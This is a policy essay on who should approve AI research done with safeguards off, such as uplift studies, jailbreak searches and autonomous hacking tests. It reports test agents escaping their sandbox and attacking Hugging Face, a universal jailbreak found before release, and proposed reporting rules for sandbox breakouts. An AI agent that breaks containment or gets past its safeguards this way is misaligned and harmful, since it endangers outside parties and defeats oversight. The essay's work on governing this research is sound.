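### What carries over to AI

The most useful lesson from the bird-flu papers is to discuss how to share the results before the work begins. A researcher who plans to look for a new way around a model's safeguards can agree in advance on who will see the method and what the paper will leave out. This is much easier than negotiating with a journal after finding something alarming.

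The 2017 framework also raises a concern about who decides which projects need review. If an AI company's own staff make that decision alone, they may overlook a hazard for the same reasons a funding agency might. Random audits of the projects that staff consider harmless would be a fairly cheap check, provided the auditor had to examine a minimum share. The auditor could also publish how many projects it examined and how many it changed without revealing dangerous methods.

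A list of dangerous agents has no obvious AI equivalent. The anthrax bacterium has changed little since 2012, so a list that includes it stays useful. A list of AI models would be out of date within months, and anyone can alter a model they have downloaded. Reviewers could instead list outcomes, such as a model giving novices meaningful help with a biological weapon. Problems with the 2024 and 2026 policies suggest that such a list would need worked examples, so that a student and a security officer would apply it the same way.

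A funding ban would also make less sense for most AI evaluations than for virus experiments. Making a flu virus more infectious creates a new danger, whereas testing a company's model with its safeguards off usually measures an existing one. The company may release the model even if the test is forbidden, and people would then know less about the danger. The comparison with virus experiments is closer when researchers train a model to be better at a dangerous task, because they are then making something new.

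The review timetable would need to change too. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the three weeks before its release, so even the 30-day review for urgent biology projects would have ended too late. A reviewer of AI projects could approve a standard set of tests and precautions in advance, then check only what differs in each new model.

Funding conditions would also miss companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for their own tests. The government could require safety reviews from companies that want federal contracts, but a company could decline the contract and run its tests without a review. Congress would have to pass a law to cover every company.

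## Who could approve safeguards-off research, and how would each handle the same project?

No existing body would review a typical safeguards-off project as a whole. A university ethics board would protect the participants and the AI company would decide whether to supply the model, but nobody would be responsible for assessing other risks. The main US proposals of 2026 would not close this gap, because they deal with the release of new models. Prior approval adds the most safety when an autonomous agent could reach other people's computers, and it mainly adds delay when a test only collects harmless text.

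### One project under today's arrangements

Suppose a university team wants to know how much a leading model helps beginners with laboratory work. It recruits 60 volunteers with no training in biology and gives each three hours to plan, but not carry out, a harmless procedure, such as making a safe strain of bacteria glow by adding a jellyfish gene. Half use the model with its biology safeguards off, and the other half use a search engine. Biologists then grade the plans without knowing which tool each volunteer had.

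The team needs the safeguards off even though the task is harmless. A filter might interrupt some volunteers or pass their questions to an older model, as Fable 5's filter did, which could make the model being tested look less helpful than it is.

| Arrangement | Would it review the project? | On what question? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Yes, because the volunteers are participants | Do they understand the risks, and is their data safe? | Often several weeks |
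| Company access program | Yes | Is the university genuine, and can it prevent misuse? | OpenAI publishes no target for biology |
| Dual-use research policy | Barely: the lead scientist may have to state that the policy doesn't cover the work | Could the work make a biological agent more dangerous? | As part of a grant application |
| Biosafety committee | No, because nobody handles engineered material | None | No wait |
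| Copyright exemptions | No, because the company has given permission | None | No wait |
| Federal framework for advanced models | No, because it has no known procedure for single experiments | None | No wait |

The company's decision matters most, and its published programs don't quite fit this project. OpenAI's biology program for existing customers loosens the safeguards but still blocks answers associated with weapons. A version with every biology safeguard off, like the one SecureBio tested, requires a separate arrangement with the company, and OpenAI publishes no way for a university to request one. The team would also need written permission to let volunteers use the model, since the usual rules are written for an organization's own staff.

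If the company said no, the team could remove the refusals from an open-weight model instead. Only the ethics board would then review the project, and the team could start sooner. But the team would be testing how much the open-weight model helps beginners, and might learn little about the stronger model it was worried about.

### What nobody would examine

The most obvious hazard in this study is that a volunteer might ask about something other than glowing bacteria. For three hours, 30 strangers would have a model that answers questions about dangerous pathogens just as readily. The ethics board would focus on harm to the volunteers, and the company would mostly check the university's credentials. A researcher could sit in on each session, or a monitor could end it if the conversation went off topic. Neither precaution would affect the scores, but under the current rules nobody has to ask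 for either.

It is also unclear who would check whether the harmless procedure is a good substitute for a dangerous one. If the procedure is so easy that people can complete it with a search engine, the model will appear to add nothing, and the company could cite this result as evidence that the model is safe. A journal's reviewers might notice the problem, but only after the team had finished the study.

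Finally, nobody would compare the two approvals. For instance, the ethics board might approve keeping full transcripts for ten years while the company assumes that the university will delete them.

### The proposals for an industry body

Several proposals are modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for US brokerage firms. The industry funds it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

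In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Under his plan, developers would at first volunteer their most capable models for review up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and signs of deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States.

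The plan exempts less capable models from startups and universities. This exemption helps a university that builds a small model but doesn't address experiments on someone else's large one. Hassabis doesn't discuss who may use a model with its safeguards off, but he wants outside auditors to help with the tests, which might give some independent researchers access.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan within the administration. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reported that the new regulator would answer to the SEC and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing the idea. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wrote that it would answer to a Treasury official instead. The administration hasn't published the plan, and Bloomberg reported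 that it was unclear what tests the regulator would require. Nothing reported about the plan suggests it covers researchers.

The federal version then stalled. The Information reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* that officials had circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body for the leading AI companies. The draft didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

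The three companies decided to go ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. As far as the public record shows, it had not opened by early December.

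The new body's power to certify auditors could greatly affect researchers, even though the plan isn't about them. If companies gave reduced-safeguard models only to certified auditors, the body would in effect decide who could do this research. A university team planning one study might find certification too expensive.

### Senator Warner's bill

The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, a bill introduced on July 21 by U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, would make government testing mandatory. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its parameters, at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access. After that, it could be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available without security guidance from the NSA.

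The bill calls this guidance voluntary and doesn't give the NSA power to forbid a release. It also sets no deadline for the guidance, so a developer that missed the 21-day rule could keep paying fines while waiting for it.

Warner's bill does more for researchers than the Hassabis and Treasury plans. It would create a subsidized test environment where companies, federal agencies and "qualified independent expert participants" could do security research on frontier models before release. The NSA would set the terms, which could limit what researchers publish when necessary to protect classified or proprietary information. The bill doesn't define "qualified" or specify whether a company could call an embarrassing safeguard failure proprietary.

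A team looking for bypasses might benefit from this environment, but the study with volunteers would not fit easily into a secure NSA facility. The bill shields certain AI companies from lawsuits when they share threat information with the government, but it gives no protection to people who bypass a public model's safeguards, including researchers.

The bill was still pending in September, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

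Other bills also focus on companies. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed outside reviewers would assess the safety policies of the largest developers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut their models down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security issue emergency orders backed by fines of up to $20 million a day. The Secretary could use that power to stop a dangerous experiment at a company, but only after someone had noticed it.

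### The case for and against each approver

**The company alone.** A company knows its model best and can switch it off within seconds. Internal review can also handle many cases. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, reports that Microsoft's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 since 2019 and once refused to put facial recognition on police body cameras. But a company that controls all access to its model also controls who can criticize it. If it turned down the study with volunteers, outsiders couldn't tell whether it feared misuse or bad publicity.

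**The company could decide, with an independent body hearing appeals.** The company's monitoring would stay in place, but it would have to give reasons for a refusal. The appeals body would cost little to run because most applicants would never need it. It could correct an overly cautious refusal but not an overconfident approval, because people appeal only when they are refused. When OpenAI approved its own test in the summer of 2026, nobody had any reason to appeal, and the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

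**A committee at the researcher's institution** can visit the room where the volunteers will sit and ask who will be watching them. Its members may also know that a professor is often careless with data. But few universities have anyone who can judge whether a sandbox will contain a capable agent, and colleagues may be reluctant to refuse a project that brings in money. AI companies would also need to create such committees for their own tests, which no law requires.

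**An industry-funded body** could hire experts whom few universities or agencies can afford. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) puts the pay of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year. The body could also write one set of conditions for all its members, so a researcher would apply once instead of three times.

The main objection is that the companies would control the body. Thomas suggests giving independent members a majority on the board and funding the body through a charge on computing providers, so that no developer could threaten to withhold money. He also expects member companies to want strict enforcement against their rivals. They do have that incentive, but it wouldn't help a researcher whose findings embarrass every company equally.

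The history of accounting standards shows that an industry body can become more independent, though slowly. Gadinis recounts that the accounting profession set up an international standards committee in 1973 and ran it as a club for about 25 years. The profession separated the board from the industry in 2001, after the SEC refused to recognize the committee's rules without changes. The three AI companies are starting without a supervisor that could apply similar pressure.

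**A government agency.** An agency can bind companies that wouldn't volunteer, and it can use secret intelligence about attackers. It also doesn't depend on selling the model. But Gadinis points out that since a Supreme Court ruling in June 2026, the president can dismiss the leaders of almost any federal agency. An official who approved a study that embarrassed a company the White House favors might be fired. In August, five Democratic senators complained that the administration was reviewing models case by case under opaque standards, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026).

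The NSA would have another conflict of interest, because the US government can choose to keep a software flaw secret for its own use instead of disclosing it. A researcher who found a serious bypass in the NSA's test environment might therefore wonder whether the company would hear about it promptly. Warner's bill would direct agencies to examine whether the government's process for making these disclosure decisions can handle flaws in AI systems.

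**No prior approval, but protection for good conduct.** Researchers could start at once and criticize anyone, as long as they followed published rules on avoiding harm and reporting flaws. This approach has worked reasonably well for security research on devices that people own. But it can't stop a dangerous project before it starts, and it can't make a company supply a reduced-safeguard model, so the team with the volunteers would still have to ask for one.

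### How the approvers compare

No approver has a track record with AI research of every kind, so some of these ratings come from biology, finance or software security.

| Approver | Independence | Expertise | Speed | Coverage | Power to stop work | Care for third parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company alone | Low: OpenAI's own staff cleared gpt-oss for release | High: OpenAI could build a worst-case version of gpt-oss | Mixed: Anthropic approved one applicant the same day, but some tiers take weeks | Its hosted models, but not downloaded copies of gpt-oss | High if staff use it: OpenAI let a suspicious run continue in June | Low: Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did |
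| Company with appeal | Medium: METR reviewed the gpt-oss study but needed OpenAI's consent to publish | High: outside reviewers improved the gpt-oss tests | Medium: the 2024 safe harbor proposal suggested 30 days | Same as the company | Stays with the company, as in the 2024 proposal | Low: Hugging Face would have had no decision to appeal |
| Institution's committee | Medium: biosafety committees include outsiders, but Texas A&M still hid an infection | Uneven: Boston University could judge its laboratory, but small colleges lack experts | High for routine genetic work, which can start on registration | Limited: companies without NIH money can ignore the biosafety rules | Varies: Zurich's ethics committee could only advise | Uneven: Reddit users learned of the Zurich study afterward |
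| Industry-funded body | Medium: FINRA's board has 12 public and 10 industry members | Potentially high: the US power-grid body draws on industry engineers | Unproven: Hassabis allows up to 30 days per model | Members only: FINRA covers brokerage firms, not their critics | High at FINRA, but undecided for the AI companies' body | Unproven: the AI companies' body would set rules for reporting incidents |
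| Government agency | High toward companies, low toward the president, as the June order against Anthropic suggests | Uneven: CAISI tested Fable 5, but the June order gave no technical details | Uneven: Fable 5 was offline in three days, while two bird-flu projects waited over four years | Depends on the law: federal reviewers never saw Boston University's virus | High: the June order took two models offline | Uneven: British hospitals lost access to Anthropic's models overnight |
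| Protection without approval | High: researchers broke into voting machines at DEF CON | Unchecked: security researchers judge their own precautions | Immediate under the copyright exemption | Devices that researchers own, but not ChatGPT | None until after the harm, under the copyright exemption | Depends on the researcher: the copyright exemption requires a setting designed to avoid harm |

The company has the best means of stopping an experiment, but it is the least independent judge of whether the experiment should go ahead. This is a reason to have an outsider approve the project while the company keeps its monitoring and emergency shutoff.

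The table also suggests that no single approver suits every project. A lack of advance review is an advantage when researchers test a chatbot for bias, but a serious defect when they run an agent that can break into networks.

### Matching the review to the hazard

A graded scheme would ask for more review as the possible harm increased, as biosafety rules do. Two questions could sort most projects:

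- Could the model run programs or use a network in a way that might affect outsiders? If so, the project needs approval before it starts.
- Could the project produce dangerous answers, or a bypass that other people could reuse? If so, the team registers a plan and a reviewer checks it quickly.

If the answer to both questions is no, the researcher can start immediately and rely on protection for good conduct. A team that learns midway that an answer has changed would have to stop and move to the stricter level.

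The study with volunteers would need registration. Its model can only write text, but some of that text could be dangerous. A reviewer could ask who will watch the sessions, what happens if a volunteer changes the subject, and when the university will delete the transcripts. These questions take an afternoon to answer, and they cover most of what the ethics board and the company would miss.

### A bias test on a public chatbot

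Suppose a student sends a public chatbot 5,000 loan applications that differ only in the applicants' names, to see whether it treats some groups worse. The answers can't help anyone build a weapon, the chatbot can't act on other computers, and the result wouldn't show anyone how to get around its safeguards.

Prior approval would add almost nothing to safety here. A 30-day review could easily take longer than the experiment, and if the company were the reviewer, it could delay a finding that might hurt its sales. The student mainly needs a promise that the company won't close the account over unusual-looking traffic, and published limits on how many requests to send.

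The student might then try to get the chatbot to produce slurs about each group, and discover a method that also bypasses its other safeguards. That discovery would move the project to registration. The student could still publish the bias results immediately, since only the new method needs careful handling.

### A search for bypasses of biology filters

A team that looks for ways past a model's biology filters creates a greater hazard, because both the answers and the method could help an attacker. Before the work starts, a reviewer should settle four points:

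1. Does the team need truly dangerous questions, or would milder ones show whether the filter works?
2. Who will see the answers, and where will the team store them?
3. When will the company hear of a bypass?
4. What will the team publish, and by what date if the company hasn't fixed the problem?

The reviewer doesn't have to inspect any equipment, so a week should be enough. The company should know about the project so it doesn't mistake the team for criminals, but it shouldn't be able to veto the project without giving reasons the team can challenge. OpenAI's private biology bounty already permits such searches, but its nondisclosure agreement makes it a poor choice for a team that wants to tell the public how well the safeguards work.

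Researchers can publish a result without the method. Gadinis notes that AISI received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a universal jailbreak and published that finding.

Review adds some safety in this case, mostly by controlling what happens to the results. It does less to control the search, because criminals can look for the same bypass without registering. A slow review could even make people less safe. If honest researchers have to wait three months to start, a flaw they would have found and reported stays open three months longer.

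### An autonomous hacking test

The case for prior approval is strongest when a capable agent will try to break into a simulated network with its cyber safeguards off. The harm can spread to strangers within minutes, and a court or an appeals body can't undo it. The approver should work outside the organization that wants the results, and its approval should depend on these conditions:

- Someone has inspected the actual machines, not just the plan.
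- A live monitor can stop the agent if it leaves the permitted targets.
- A named person will contact any outsiders whom the agent affects.
- The approval expires when a stronger model takes the test, or when an agent crosses its boundary.

An inspection would probably have caught the network error at Irregular, and the expiry rule would have made AISI reconsider internet access before it tested Mythos 5.

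The expiry rule would have done more to prevent the attack on Hugging Face than approval at the start, because OpenAI would have needed an outsider's consent to resume testing after its agents knocked out an internal service in early July. The agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about, and an outside reviewer might well have approved the original plan.

Reporting rules could support this kind of approval. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, argues that the bill would require a developer to report within 72 hours any model that broke out of its sandbox, even if it did no harm. An approver that saw those reports could tighten its conditions before the next test.

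The review still has to fit into the few weeks evaluators get before a release. An approver that had already inspected the test environment could spend a day or two on each new model. A new environment, or a request for live internet access, would justify a longer review.

### Who decides how risky a project is

Researchers would usually choose the level themselves, since nobody else knows about the project yet. As with the 2017 virus rules, hazardous projects could fail to reach reviewers, so an independent auditor should have to check a minimum share of the projects that researchers place at the lowest level.

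Open-weight models are harder to bring under an approval process, because a student can remove a model's refusals at home and tell no one. Thomas would let businesses deploy only approved open-weight models, and would require them to attest that they hadn't trained the model to weaken its safeguards. He doesn't mention an exception for research. If regulators treated a university as a deployer because it gave an altered model to 60 volunteers, the rule could forbid the study that would show whether the model is dangerous.

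Universities, funders and journals could instead ask researchers for proof of registration before they pay for or publish hazardous work on open-weight models. That would reach most academics, whose careers depend on grants and papers, but not anonymous hobbyists.
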